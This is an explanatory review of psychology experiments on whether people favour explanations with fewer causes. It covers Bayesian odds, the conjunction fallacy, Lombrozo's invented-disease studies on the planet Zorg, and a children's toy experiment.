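# Lay preferences for simple versus complex explanations

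## What makes an explanation simple, and when simplicity counts as evidence

People often have to choose between two explanations of the same facts without being able to check either one. Psychologists have studied such choices experimentally since at least the early 1990s, mostly with participants who have no training in the subject. They have looked closely at simplicity, with conflicting results. In some experiments, people favour an explanation with one cause over an explanation with two, even when the stated probabilities favour the two. In others, people give higher ratings to explanations that are longer, more detailed or richer in causes. Part of the conflict arises because "simple" can refer to several properties that need not occur together.

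Earth has seasons because its axis is tilted, but many people wrongly believe that summer is hot because Earth is closer to the Sun then. NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?* explains that the axis points in the same direction all year as Earth travels round the Sun. The northern half therefore leans towards the Sun and receives its rays more directly around June, and the southern half does around December. Earth's distance from the Sun varies between 91.4 and 94.5 million miles, but Earth is nearest in January, during the northern winter. A listener who doesn't know when Earth is nearest, and who hears both explanations, is comparing a short, plausible one with a longer one that involves some geometry.

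### What people mean by "simple"

The distance answer is shorter, less detailed and easier to read than the tilt answer. It also states no mechanism, meaning the steps by which a cause produces its effect. It hardly needs one, since everybody knows that fires are hotter close up. But each answer names one cause, so the two are equally simple if simplicity is measured by counting causes.

Most experimenters measure an explanation's simplicity by counting its causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, chose this measure because Newton had framed his rule of simplicity in terms of causes and because numbers are easy to compare. Others have followed, and in this literature the "simpler" explanation is the one with fewer causes unless a study states another measure.

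An explanation's length is a poor guide to how many causes it includes. Lombrozo discusses a 1993 experiment in which the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman named Cheryl, who has felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. "Mononucleosis, no exercise and a virus" explains all this with three causes in six words. A doctor could instead say that Cheryl is pregnant and spend a page describing how pregnancy brings on each complaint, but that explanation would include only one cause.

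The hormones the page mentions are causes too, and if every step of a mechanism counts, the total depends on how finely the speaker divides the process. One solution is to count only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained (also called root causes). Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, separated the two counts with examples like that of a patient who is tired and losing weight. One explanation is that insomnia and a poor appetite arose independently, which makes two causes, both unexplained. Another is that depression caused the insomnia and the poor appetite, which makes three causes, of which only the depression is unexplained. The first explanation has fewer causes, but the second has fewer unexplained causes.

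The conflict is milder when the causes form a single chain. Suppose heart disease explains a heart attack, and metabolic syndrome led to the heart disease. Including metabolic syndrome adds a second cause but still leaves only one unexplained. Similarly, Earth's tilt explains the seasons, and NASA traces the tilt to a collision early in Earth's history with a large body called Theia. Including the collision adds a cause, but the collision is then the only cause that the explanation doesn't account for.

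The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* draws a related distinction between parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of thing a theory postulates, and elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of its principles. Increasing one often reduces the other. For example, astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone could observe it directly. Adding a planet let them explain the wobbles in other planets' orbits without complicating the laws of motion.

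People readily mistake the ease of processing information, which psychologists call processing fluency, for the countable kinds of simplicity. The mathematician Henri Poincaré complained that "everyone calls simple what he finds easy to understand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*). Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, argues that formal simplicity and ease are generally unrelated. For example, people notice that a figure is symmetrical more readily than they notice that it contains the same shape twice, although mirroring a shape means copying, shifting and flipping it, while repeating it takes only copying and shifting. Endress also holds that people prefer simpler hypotheses only when those hypotheses are easier to process. The preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* lends this some support. In its experiments,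 people sometimes favoured the simpler explanation, but this bias disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly without changing the number of causes.

### Bayes' rule and the plane crash

None of these properties is by itself a reason to believe an explanation. Sober (2026) remarks in *Ockham's Razor* that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but that does not show why simplicity should bear on truth. The usual argument that it does is based on probability and uses three terms.

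An explanation's prior probability is how probable it is before considering the facts it is meant to explain, and its posterior probability is how probable it is after considering them. Its likelihood, in the technical sense, is how probable those facts would be if the explanation were true, not how probable the explanation itself is. For someone who knows little astronomy, the idea that the seasons come from changes in the Earth's distance from the sun may have a fairly high prior probability. But its likelihood is very low, because if distance caused summer, both hemispheres would warm up together, and in fact one has summer while the other has winter.

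Bayes' rule combines these quantities. For two competing explanations it is easiest to use in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With A for one explanation, "B and C" for its rival, and E for the evidence, the same rule reads:

P(A | E) / P(B and C | E) = [P(A) / P(B and C)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B and C)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence given that A is true.

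Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, illustrate the rule with a plane crash. Either the landing system failed (A), or the wings and the engine both failed (B and C). Suppose each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and is independent of the others. Then A has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and B and C together have a prior of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000,000. The prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the simple explanation. If each explanation would make a crash certain, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior odds are also 1,000 to 1.

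The odds change if black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. Johnson and colleagues suppose that the crash and the smoke together would have a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the landing system had failed, and would be certain if the wings and engine had. The likelihood ratio is then 1/10,000. Multiplying the prior odds of 1,000 by this ratio gives 1/10, so the odds are now 10 to 1 in favor of the complex account.

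The simple account started out 1,000 times more probable than the other, so evidence 1,000 times less likely under the simple account than under its rival would have made the two equally probable. Weaker evidence would have left the simple account more probable. Simplicity enters this calculation only through the prior, as a fixed advantage that strong enough evidence can outweigh. The odds also compare only these two accounts, and a third explanation, such as pilot error, might be more probable than either.

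### The conjunction rule

A law of probability lies behind the low prior of the double failure. A conjunction, a statement that two things are both true, cannot be more probable than either of its parts:

P(B and C) ≤ P(B), and P(B and C) ≤ P(C)

Every crash in which the wings and the engine both failed is also a crash in which the engine failed, so the first cannot be more probable than the second. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

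The rule only compares a combined explanation with its own parts. It ranks "wings and engine" below "engine", but it does not rank "wings and engine" below "landing system", because the landing system is not part of that pair. The smoke could therefore reverse the odds between those two explanations without violating any law of probability.

Which explanation is more probable also depends on whether the shorter one leaves the extra cause open or denies it. If "the landing system failed" leaves open whether the engine failed, then "the landing system failed and so did the engine" cannot be more probable, even if smoke in the air makes it look like the better explanation because it accounts for the smoke. If the speaker instead means "the landing system failed and the engine did not", the explanation is exclusive, the conjunction rule no longer applies, and the longer explanation may well be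 more probable. Sober calls dropping the extra cause without comment a "razor of silence" and asserting that it is absent a "razor of denial".

### When a preference becomes a bias

If someone knows only that a plane crashed, picking the landing system over the wings and engine is good reasoning on the numbers given. Preferring the simpler explanation is therefore not in itself an error. Statisticians have another argument for simplicity, based on prediction. A theory that is complicated enough can fit existing data perfectly, but such theories often do badly on new data because they were partly fitted to noise.

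Some evidence suggests that favouring simpler explanations helps lay people judge correctly. The preprint *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies in which 766 people judged which of two explanations was more likely, with either accuracy or efficiency as their goal. Participants used simplicity more when aiming for accuracy, and its use was associated with slower, more accurate judgments. This association doesn't show that using simplicity improved accuracy, since careful people may make more use of every clue, but the results fit poorly with the idea that favouring fewer causes is just a lazy shortcut.

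Still, the argument from priors depends on assumptions about the subject matter, as Sober insists arguments from simplicity generally do. The crash example assumes that the failures are about equally common and that they are independent. If either assumption is false, the simple account's advantage shrinks or disappears. If one engine failure in ten also wrecked a wing, the double failure would have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the simple account would start with odds of 10 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. If the failures were independent but landing systems failed only once in ten million, the double failure would be favored by 10 to 1 before the evidence of smoke was considered.

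A simplicity bias means favouring the simpler explanation by more than the available probabilities justify, which is narrower than merely preferring it. To show a bias, an experimenter therefore has to know how strong a preference the probabilities justify. The experiment about Cheryl does not establish a bias. Participants rated pregnancy well above the combination of mononucleosis, a virus and no exercise, but Lombrozo points out that they could have been relying on probability alone. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how probable each cause was, and when Lombrozo multiplied the figures for the three causes, the product was lower than the figure for the single cause in every set of materials.

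A study therefore has to supply evidence about probability that is independent of the number of causes. At a minimum, participants need to know how common each cause is and how reliably it produces the symptoms. They also need some basis for judging whether the causes tend to occur together and whether anything else could be responsible. Lombrozo invented the diseases so that participants would have no prior beliefs about them. An alien on an imaginary planet has two symptoms, one of which is "sore minttels". One disease always causes both symptoms, two others always cause one each, and nothing else is known to cause either. The one-disease and two-disease explanations both make the symptoms certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and only the priors matter. Once the experimenter states how many aliens have each disease, people's choices can be compared with a right answer, assuming the diseases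 occur independently.

### Most probable and most satisfying

Lombrozo asked her participants which explanation was "most satisfying." She avoided asking which was most likely because people might have taken that wording as a hint about which standard to apply. Her choice of wording affects every conclusion one can draw from their answers.

An explanatory virtue is a property that makes an explanation better as an explanation, such as simplicity or breadth (the range of facts it covers). In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo reports that philosophers call an explanation's virtues its "loveliness" and its probability its "likeliness". Many people infer likeliness from loveliness. In 1965, the philosopher Gilbert Harman named this "inference to the best explanation", which means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than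 any rival would.

Whether an explanation's virtues count as evidence for it depends on whether they track probability, and some plausibly do. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) splits the logarithm of an explanation's probability into a sum of terms. Two concern the evidence, measuring how well the explanation predicts each fact alone and how far it links the facts together. The others are priors that vary with context and values that do not depend on the evidence. A preference for few causes would belong among these values. On this scheme, it can legitimately contribute to a judgment of probability if it is not given too much weight.

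People judge how satisfying an explanation is differently from how probable it is. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, gave 233 American adults the priors and likelihoods of competing diagnoses as percentages, then had some estimate how probable each diagnosis was and others rate how satisfying it was, both on 100-point scales. For each extra point of prior probability, probability estimates rose by about 0.54 points and satisfaction ratings by only 0.18. A participant who rates the one-disease explanation as more satisfying therefore may not think it more probable, and an experimenter who wants to show that the participant is wrong about probability has to ask about probability as well.

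## Choosing between one cause and two when probabilities are stated

The experiment about Cheryl, the woman with the upset stomach, began as a test of a theory that does not use probability. Thagard's *Explanatory coherence* (1989) proposed that people accept a hypothesis when it fits well with their other beliefs. A hypothesis fits with the facts it explains and with any deeper hypothesis that explains it, and it conflicts with claims that contradict it. According to Van Overwalle's *Causal Explanation as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), Read and Marcus-Newhall drew four predictions from this theory. People should prefer explanations that cover more of the facts, are simpler, and are themselves explained. They should also find an explanation less convincing when it has good alternatives.

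*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* describes the case of Cheryl, whose three complaints could be explained by pregnancy alone or by a combination of three narrow causes (no exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus). Each narrow cause covers only one complaint, so pregnancy beats each of them on coverage. Together, the narrow causes cover all three complaints, so according to the theory, pregnancy's only advantage over the combination is simplicity. Participants rated pregnancy above the combination both when asked how probable the explanations were and when asked how good they were.

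But participants who cared only about probability could have given the same ratings. If the three narrow causes are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 10, the probability of all three together is 1 in 1,000. Pregnancy could be fifty times less probable than any one of them and still be twice as probable as the combination. Lombrozo also assumed independence when she multiplied the participants' own estimates for the three causes. That assumption is doubtful because mononucleosis is a good reason to stop exercising, so her product probably somewhat understates the combination's probability.

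Thagard's computer program for calculating coherence, called ECHO, closely reproduced the participants' ratings. Van Overwalle pointed out that ECHO ignores how often a cause and its effect occur together, and built a different network that learns from those frequencies. It also reproduced the pattern of ratings, often more closely than ECHO did. Because both models fit, the ratings can't show whether participants were relying on coherence or on frequencies.

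In a 1994 master's thesis at the University of Birmingham, which Lombrozo describes, Lagnado asked participants to explain a patient's two symptoms. The patient had either one disease that could cause both symptoms or two diseases that could each cause one. Lagnado told participants the probability of having the single disease and the probability of having both of the others. Most participants preferred the more probable explanation and rated the two equally good when their probabilities were equal. Nobody chose the single disease when it was less probable than the pair.

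These results seem to show that simplicity doesn't affect people's choices once they know the probabilities, but Lagnado tested only 20 people, all graduate students in computer science. Each saw the same problem three times with only the probabilities changed, so they could have guessed what the experimenter was interested in. Lagnado acknowledged that this made strong conclusions impossible.

### An alien with sore minttels and purple spots

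Lombrozo's invented-disease task is Lagnado's problem, except that each participant saw only one version. The participant plays a doctor on the planet Zorg, which has 750 aliens. One of them, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never purple spots, and a Humel infection always causes purple spots but never sore minttels. Pairing a familiar symptom with a meaningless one made it harder for participants to guess from experience whether the two usually occur together.

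Participants then picked the most satisfying explanation from six options, which were each disease alone and each pair of diseases. Only two were serious candidates, because the others either left a symptom unexplained, as Morad's disease alone does with the spots, or included an unnecessary disease, as Tritchet's syndrome plus Morad's disease does.

In Experiment 1, 48 students each received one of two versions of a problem. In the first, students learned nothing about how common the diseases were, and 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome, the explanation with fewer causes. In the second, two diseases each caused both symptoms, but one affected about 50 aliens and the other about 73, and 92% chose the more common disease. So when nothing else separates two explanations, people prefer the one with fewer causes or the more probable one.

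Lombrozo asked participants to explain their choices in writing. Of those who chose Tritchet's syndrome, 17% mentioned simplicity (or called the explanation "prettier" or the like), 39% pointed out that the one disease was enough, and another 39% said it was more probable, generally writing that Treda was more likely to have one disease than two. This last group may well have been right. Lagnado had suggested that people who know nothing about the diseases assume they are about equally common, and on that assumption one disease is more probable than two, so Lombrozo had to rule out the assumption to show a bias.

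### Fifty aliens against five hundred

In Experiment 2, Lombrozo gave 144 students the same problem but also told them how many of the 750 aliens had each disease (the base rates). The single disease always affected 50 aliens. Lombrozo varied the numbers for the other two diseases to make eight sets of base rates, and assigned 18 students to each set. The single disease ranged from 15 times as probable as the pair to one-tenth as probable.

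In the set least favourable to the simple explanation, 50 aliens have the disease that causes both symptoms, 610 have one of the other diseases and 620 have the third. The single disease therefore has a probability of 50/750, or about 6.7%. If the other two diseases are independent, the probability that an alien has both is:

610/750 × 620/750 = 0.813 × 0.827 = 0.672

About 504 of the 750 aliens would have both diseases, and 50 would have the single disease. Since both explanations make the symptoms certain, the odds are roughly 10 to 1 in favour of two diseases. Even so, 7 of the 18 students (39%) chose the single disease.

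Over all eight sets, 71% of the students chose the single disease, although it was more probable in only one. The base rates did affect their choices, as the share fell from 94% in the set most favourable to a single disease to 39% in the least favourable. But even when two diseases were twice as probable as one, two-thirds of the students still chose one.

This calculation leaves open whether an alien with the single disease also has one of the others. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, later noted that participants could instead have read the options as exclusive, but in these sets that reading would make the single disease even less probable relative to the pair.

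Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the result. The students also had to solve a problem that required multiplying two probabilities, and 69% got it right. *Simplicity in Explanation* (Lombrozo and Rutstein, 2004), an earlier report on the project, describes such a problem, in which participants compared the chance of winning at two slot machines with the chance of winning at a third. In both reports, those who solved the problem were hardly more likely to choose the pair of diseases than those who didn't. Most of these students evidently knew how to multiply probabilities but either didn't think to do so for Treda or didn't consider it relevant to what makes an explanation satisfying.

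About half of the students appealed to probability when they explained their choice, and this proportion changed little with the base rates. But as the pair became more probable, fewer students said the single disease was likely and more said the pair was. Lombrozo and Rutstein report that many people still defended the single disease as more probable when it was only half as probable as the pair. At least some participants, then, mistakenly thought one disease was more likely, rather than knowingly choosing a less probable explanation for its elegance.

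### The 4-to-1 head start

How strong is the preference? Lombrozo estimated this with a logistic regression, which relates the share of people making a choice to the odds in its favour. Write s for the share choosing the single disease and r for the odds in its favour according to the base rates. The model is:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × ln(r)

If a is 0 and b is 1, the share of people choosing the single disease equals its posterior probability. At odds of 1 to 10 for the single disease, one person in eleven would choose it. If b is below 1, people respond too weakly to the base rates. If a is above 0, they lean towards the single disease even when the base rates make the two explanations equally probable.

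The best fit had a at 1.306 and b at 0.795. If b is treated as 1, the constant a multiplies the odds by e to the power 1.306, or about 3.7. Lombrozo rounds this to 4 and gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 6. As a group, the students chose as if the simple explanation started with odds of about 4 to 1 in its favour and they then applied the base rates correctly. Lombrozo describes this initial advantage as a higher prior probability. She treats the base rates as later evidence, so "prior" here refers to what simplicity contributes before considering how common the diseases are.

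When the odds of the single disease are 1 to 10, multiplying by the head start of 4 gives odds of 0.4 to 1, so 29% of students (0.4/1.4) should choose the single disease. The table compares predictions of this kind with students' actual choices in five of the eight sets.

| Odds from the base rates (one disease : two) | Aliens expected to have both of the other diseases | Share expected from the base rates alone | Share expected with a 4-to-1 head start | Share who chose one disease |
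|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 3 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9:10 | 56 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2:3 | 73 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1:2 | 100 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 504 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

The head start fits the data much better than the base rates alone, but the fit is still rough. The gap between 29% and 39% in the last row amounts to two students. With 18 people in a set, an observed 39% is compatible with a true share from about 17% to 64%. Any single row is therefore weak evidence, as is the slight rise in the share between odds of 2:3 and 1:2.

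It is also uncertain whether the bias is purely a head start. According to Lombrozo and Rutstein, people might convert simplicity into probability, giving a simple explanation a fixed boost and then counting the numbers in full, or they might value simplicity and probability separately and balance the two. The conversion account requires b to be 1. The estimate of 0.795 was not significantly different from 1, which Lombrozo takes to mean that the group gave the base rates their proper weight. But its standard error was 0.217, so the data are also consistent with a value as low as about 0.4. Putting the fitted 0.795 into the equation gives 37% for the last row, which is closer to the observed 39% than the prediction from the head start alone. Some of these students may have given the numbers too little weight.

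The 4 to 1 figure also describes the group and may not describe any individual student. Each student made one choice. If every student had started with odds of exactly 4 to 1 in favor of the simple explanation, adjusted them for the stated probabilities, and picked the likelier explanation, all of them would have chosen one disease at stated odds of 1 to 2, and none would have at 1 to 10. The actual shares were 67% and 39%. The same curve could come from a group in which some people always prefer one cause, some multiply the probabilities, and others rely on a vague impression of the numbers.

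The recent preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* more directly disputes the idea that people give simple explanations a higher prior probability. Mathematical errors biased its participants' estimates of prior probabilities towards the complex explanation. Any simplicity bias appeared only when participants judged explanations in light of the facts to be explained.

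### Whether people think diseases exclude each other

All these odds assume that the two diseases occur independently. People who believe that having one disease protects against another would expect the two together to be rarer than the multiplication suggests, and could reasonably choose the single disease. Lombrozo and Rutstein asked 20 students whether someone with one disease is more or less likely to have another with similar symptoms, and 80% said less likely. But when Lombrozo asked 20 students the question without mentioning similar symptoms, they split evenly.

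Lombrozo and Rutstein therefore turned to books, for which people expect the opposite. Of those asked, 80% thought that having read one book makes a person more likely to have read another on a similar topic. They then rewrote the alien problem with books in place of diseases and knowledge of facts in place of symptoms. One book contained both of the facts an alien knew, and two other books contained one each. The pair was 1.5 times more probable than the single book. If beliefs about dependence explained the preference for a single cause, fewer people should have chosen the single explanation for books than for diseases, but 11 of 24 (46%) chose it in each version. With only 24 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the result gives no sign that people choose one disease because they think having one makes another less likely.

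### Seeing the cases one by one

People rarely learn how common something is from a printed number, so in Experiment 3 Lombrozo had 108 students learn how common each disease was by observing cases. They watched on a computer as a research team tested 75 aliens for each disease in turn. The aliens appeared in groups on ten screens, each lasting two seconds, and a sign such as a red dot on the forehead marked those with the disease. The students then chose an explanation for Treda's symptoms and afterwards estimated what percentage of the population had each disease.

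Lombrozo used four of the earlier sets of odds, with 27 students for each. At 15:1, 96% chose the single disease, compared with 59% at 9:10, 56% at 1:2 and 41% at 1:10. The share at 9:10 was much lower than before (59% against 89%), but the other three were close to the earlier results. The fitted constant was also smaller, at 0.77, which corresponds to a head start of about 2 to 1. The value of b was 0.62, so these students did underweight the frequencies somewhat. The head start may have dropped partly because Lombrozo excluded ten people who had misread the problem.

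On average, the students estimated the frequencies of the diseases very accurately, but those who chose the single disease when it was unlikely remembered it as more common than it had been. Its true frequency was 5 aliens in 75, or about 7%. At odds of 1 to 2, students who chose it estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. At 1 to 10, the averages were 29% and 10%. This last difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the effect was clear when the two sets were combined. Estimates of the other two diseases showed no such difference.

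Lombrozo concludes that the students chose first and that their choice then distorted their memory of the frequencies. She argues that people who were simply bad at judging frequencies should have made the same mistake in every set, but the overestimates appeared only where the simple explanation was improbable. This is plausible but not conclusive. At 15:1, all but one of the students chose the single disease, which left hardly anyone to compare them with, so her evidence comes mostly from the 9:10 set. The students also gave their estimates only after choosing, so the experiment did not record what they believed beforehand.

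Misjudged frequencies could account for some of the simplicity preference at odds of 1 to 2, but the errors were far too small to account for it at 1 to 10. At 1 to 2, the pair had a true probability of about 13%. A student who believed that 19% of aliens had the single disease, and who was right about the other diseases, would have been correct to choose it. At 1 to 10, the pair had a probability of 67%, so even a belief that 29% had the single disease would not have justified the choice.

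### Removing the multiplication

Students in Experiments 2 and 3 had to work out or guess how many aliens had two diseases at once. In Experiment 4, Lombrozo went back to printed numbers, with odds of 2 to 3, and told one group how many aliens had each pair of diseases. About 73 aliens had both of the diseases needed for the two-cause explanation, and 50 had the single disease. Only 17% of the students in that group chose the single disease, compared with 61% of the students given the same base rates in Experiment 2.

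The extra numbers may have hinted that probability was what mattered. To check this, Lombrozo gave a second group the original problem but asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, which is at least as strong a hint. In this group, 46% chose the single disease, which is significantly more than 17% and not significantly different from 61%. Lombrozo and Rutstein found the same share at the same odds when they asked about satisfaction, so the change of wording may have made no difference.

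Nearly half of a group of able students gave the wrong answer when asked directly which explanation was most likely, so simplicity bias affects judgments of probability as well as taste in explanations. But one sentence of information removed most of the bias. Lombrozo interprets this as evidence that people rely on simplicity only when they are unsure of the probabilities. That would also explain why Lagnado's students did so well, since he had told them the probability of the pair of causes.

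The added sentence changed several things at once, though, and the experiment can't separate their effects. People no longer had to multiply the probabilities themselves, and they learned that the diseases do occur together about as often as chance would suggest, which some may have doubted. The sentence may also have made having two diseases seem ordinary for an alien. The arithmetic mattered to some people. In the "most likely" group, those who chose the single disease were more likely to get the separate maths problem wrong (a correlation of 0.51), while in the group that knew how many aliens had each pair, the correlation almost disappeared.

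### How far the alien experiments reach

Several of the features that give Lombrozo's task a right answer also limit what the results mean for ordinary explanations.

The participants were students at what Lombrozo calls an elite university, and about 70% of them could multiply two probabilities. A less numerate public might rely more on simplicity, as the students with weaker maths did in Experiment 4, or it might pay less attention to the numbers and rely on something else.

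Some of the apparent preference for one cause came from misreading. In Experiment 2, 17 students seem to have taken the statement that a disease "never causes" a symptom to mean that the disease prevents it. On that reading, no one could have sore minttels from one disease and purple spots from another, so only the single disease could explain both symptoms. All 17 chose it, making up about one in six of the students who did. Without them, the head start for one cause falls from 3.7:1 to about 3.2:1. Lombrozo could identify these students only from their written reasons, so others may have made the same mistake without showing it in what they wrote.

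Invented diseases also remove nearly everything a person would normally use to judge an explanation, so the number of causes may stand out more than it would in a conversation about a real illness. The preprint *The Allure of Simplicity* offers indirect support for this. In experiments with 1,312 people, merely labelling an explanation "simplest" could shift choices away from what the base rates justified, but people resisted the label better when the explanations were more familiar and less mathematical. If the number of causes affects people the way the label did, an arithmetic problem about aliens is close to the setting where simplicity sways them most.

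On the other hand, the task may understate the preference for simplicity, because participants did not have to come up with the two-disease explanation themselves. Lombrozo suggests that people who have to think of their own explanations may notice that one familiar cause would be enough and never consider a combination of two.

In the alien experiments, the diseases always produce their symptoms, so the simple and complex explanations fit the facts equally well. Real explanations seldom fit equally well, and some, such as the distance explanation of the seasons, fit badly. The experiments don't show how poor a fit people will accept for a simpler explanation, which Lombrozo lists among the questions they leave open.

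The options were also all about a line long. "Treda the alien has Morad's disease and a Humel infection" is a few words longer than the option naming one disease, and neither explains how a disease makes minttels sore. A patient told that two illnesses are to blame would usually hear something about how each one works, and that extra detail could make the longer explanation more convincing or harder to follow.

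## Later choice experiments and the limits of the preference

Lombrozo's alien experiments couldn't show whether people count all the causes in an explanation or only the unexplained ones, because Tritchet's syndrome was a single unexplained cause and the rival explanation had two causes, both unexplained. Later researchers still had people weigh explanations with different numbers of causes, but changed how the causes were connected, who judged the explanations, or what people learned and did beforehand.

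### Which causes people count

Pacer and Lombrozo tested which count people follow by adding a disease that can cause other diseases. Morad's disease and Tritchet's disease together always give an alien two symptoms, but neither disease has any effect alone. An alien can develop the two diseases independently, but Hummel's disease can also cause both. Participants are told that an alien, Treda, has both symptoms, and they pick the most satisfying explanation. One option is that Treda has Hummel's disease, which caused the other two, and the other is that Treda developed those two independently and does not have Hummel's disease. As in the example of depression, insomnia and poor appetite, the first option has more causes but fewer unexplained ones.

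Someone who prefers fewer causes in total should leave Hummel's disease out, but 83% of the 18 people who saw this problem included it. Another 18 people saw a problem in which Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which produces both symptoms on its own. Including Hummel's disease in that problem adds a cause but leaves the number of unexplained causes at one, and about half, 44%, included it. Both results fit a preference for fewer unexplained causes. They don't fit a general preference for deeper causes, which would have led the second group to include Hummel's disease too.

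Participants seldom described this preference as one for simplicity. In a second, larger experiment with the same two problems, only 25 people mentioned simplicity in their reasons, and 22 of them were defending the explanation with fewer causes in total. In ordinary speech, "simple" may mean having fewer causes in total, even though most people choose the explanation with fewer unexplained causes.

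The first experiment did not rule out a purely probabilistic reason for the preference. Two diseases that occur together often have a common cause, so participants may have thought it unlikely that Treda had caught both by coincidence. In the second experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo therefore showed participants 120 aliens, ten at a time, with coloured boxes marking each alien's diseases. In the set least favourable to Hummel's disease, 54 of the aliens with the other two diseases did not have Hummel's and 18 did, so the odds were 3 to 1 against it.

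The preference survived. In the same kind of regression as Lombrozo's, with s now the share of people who included Hummel's disease and r the odds in its favour, the problem with three diseases gave:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 0.797 + 0.504 × ln(r)

The constant means that, at even odds, people would favor the explanation with one unexplained cause by about 2.2 to 1. When the odds are 3 to 1 against that explanation, the equation predicts that 56% of people will still choose it, compared with 25% if they matched their choices to the frequencies. Part of the excess arises because participants underweighted the frequencies. If they had given them full weight, the preference alone would have brought the share to about 43%. For the problem with two diseases, the constant was close to zero and the slope was not significantly different from 1, so people followed the frequencies and showed no preference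 for either explanation.

Pacer and Lombrozo excluded about half of their recruits because they failed the comprehension checks. The remaining 291 were presumably more careful than the general public, but a reanalysis with looser checks gave similar results.

A further experiment kept the odds at 2 to 1 against Hummel's disease but varied how reliably it caused the other two. In the strong version, 18 of the 19 aliens with Hummel's disease had both of the others, and in the weak version 18 of 39 did. People included Hummel's more often in the strong version, but even in the weak version 53% included it, compared with the 33% that the frequencies would justify. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people value a strong root cause because it helps them predict and control many effects at once.

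These participants may also have made a simpler mistake. In the strong version, Hummel's disease caused the other two diseases more reliably, but it was also rarer (19 aliens instead of 39), and the two changes cancel exactly. Anyone who noticed the reliability but overlooked the rarity would have leaned towards Hummel's without thinking about prediction or control.

### Remembering the evidence after choosing

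The students in Lombrozo's experiment always chose an explanation before estimating how common the diseases were, so she couldn't be sure that choosing an improbable disease had distorted their memory of how common it was. Pacer and Lombrozo tested this with 168 people by varying the order. Some explained Treda's symptoms and then estimated how many aliens had each combination of diseases. Others made the estimates before explaining Treda's symptoms, but first explained a human's sneezing so that both groups waited equally long to estimate.

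Pacer and Lombrozo measured how much each person overestimated the number of aliens supporting the Hummel's explanation relative to the number supporting its rival. When the true odds were even, the gap in this measure between people who chose Hummel's and people who didn't was about 27 aliens wider if they had chosen before estimating than if they had estimated first. When the odds were 3 to 1 against Hummel's, the gap was about 13 aliens wider. When the odds favoured Hummel's, the order made no detectable difference.

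So committing to the simpler explanation against the evidence makes people misremember the evidence as more favourable to it. Participants chose their own explanations, but the order was random, so differences between participants can't easily account for an effect of order.

### A toy that children and adults both explained

In *Occam's Rattle*, Bonawitz and Lombrozo turned the alien problem into a game for children of about four and five. A red chip dropped into a toy lights a bulb, a green chip starts a fan, and a blue chip does both. The child helps count the chips into a container, and the experimenter pours them into a bag and knocks it over towards the toy, as if by accident. The bulb and the fan both come on. The experimenter says that one or two chips may have fallen in and asks the child what they were.

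One blue chip would explain both effects, and so would a red chip with a green one. Bonawitz and Lombrozo set the odds by changing the number of chips. With one blue, three red and three green, and an equal chance that one or two chips fell, the probability of a red and a green is:

1/2 × 2 × 3/7 × 3/6 = 3/14

The probability that the blue chip fell is also 3/14 (1/14 alone plus 2/14 with a second chip). More red and green chips make the two-chip explanation more probable. The experiment tested sixteen children and sixteen adults with each set of odds.

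| Odds (blue : red and green) | Children: blue | Children: red and green | Children: other | Adults: blue | Adults: red and green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 1:2 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 1:4 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 1:6 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Children tended to choose the blue chip, but did so less often as the odds turned against it. Their preference for fewer causes was not very strict. At even odds, seven of the sixteen gave another answer, such as a blue chip and a red one, which includes a chip the explanation doesn't need.

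A second experiment ruled out some other interpretations. The new chips did not match the colours of the bulb and fan, and the total number of chips was the same at both odds. A mechanical claw replaced the spill, and children knew it was equally likely to pick up one chip or two. Ten of 20 children named the single chip at even odds, and 6 of 20 did at 1 to 6. Bonawitz and Lombrozo had meant to compare each child's answers at both odds, but more than half repeated their first answer, so only the first answers were usable.

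The adults' answers are more surprising. Only 12 of the 64 said the blue chip. About 19 would have if they had named each explanation in proportion to its probability, and about 38 would have with the 4-to-1 head start that Lombrozo estimated for her students.

Nobody told the adults which explanation was more probable. Like Lombrozo's students, they had to combine the probabilities of two causes themselves, but they still showed no preference for one cause. Adults therefore don't always give simple explanations extra weight. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that the adults didn't need to rely on simplicity because they could work out roughly what was likely to fall from a bag of chips. The question may have mattered too, since the adults were asked for a fact ("what do you think fell into the toy?"), while Lombrozo had mostly asked which explanation was most satisfying.

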